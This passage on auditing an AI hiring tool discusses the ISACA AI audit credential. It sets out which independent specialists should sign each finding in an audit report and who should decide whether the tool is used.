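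ISACA, an international association for IT auditors, launched a credential called Advanced in AI Audit in 2025. Candidates must already hold a recognised audit qualification and sit an exam on AI governance and risk, AI operations, and audit techniques. Someone who passes should know which questions to ask a data scientist. A written exam can't establish whether that person could find the invented qualifications in 299 summaries, and a practical test with known errors would be better evidence. Passing an exam also can't make an auditor independent of the client they audit next.

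### Who should sign what

For the hiring tool, it would be better to have several signed conclusions than one person vouching for everything:

| Sentence in the report | Who should sign it |
|---|---|
| "In a random sample of 25 of the year's 140 model changes, staff ran the bias test and a manager signed off before every release." | An accountant or another auditor of controls |
| "In March, version 4.2 invented qualifications in fewer than 1% of its summaries, at 95% confidence." | A technical evaluator, using a definition that experienced recruiters have approved |
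| "Recruiters caught 45 of the 50 errors we planted." | An evaluator trained in running experiments with people |
| "The tool selected women at 0.98 times the rate of men." | A statistician with no stake in the tool |
| "The tool ranks applicants lower after time spent caring for relatives. The employer's reasons and a carers' group's objections follow." | The lead assessor for the first sentence, and the employer and the carers' group for their own statements |

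Nobody who built the tool, or whose pay depends on the result, should fill any of these roles. The lead assessor must also check that the sentences fit together, because an employer could learn little about the summaries from version 4.2 from a bias figure for version 4.1. Nobody should sign a statement that "the tool is fair", but an ethicist could add an opinion on the caring gaps, under their own name and with reasons.

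A named executive at the employer should decide whether to use the tool, within legal limits and after hearing from applicants. The employer chooses which jobs the tool screens, sets the cut-off, and can switch the tool off. The vendor can't make this decision impartially because it earns money if the employer uses the tool. The assessor shouldn't make it either, because they would then have to examine the results of their own decision the following year.
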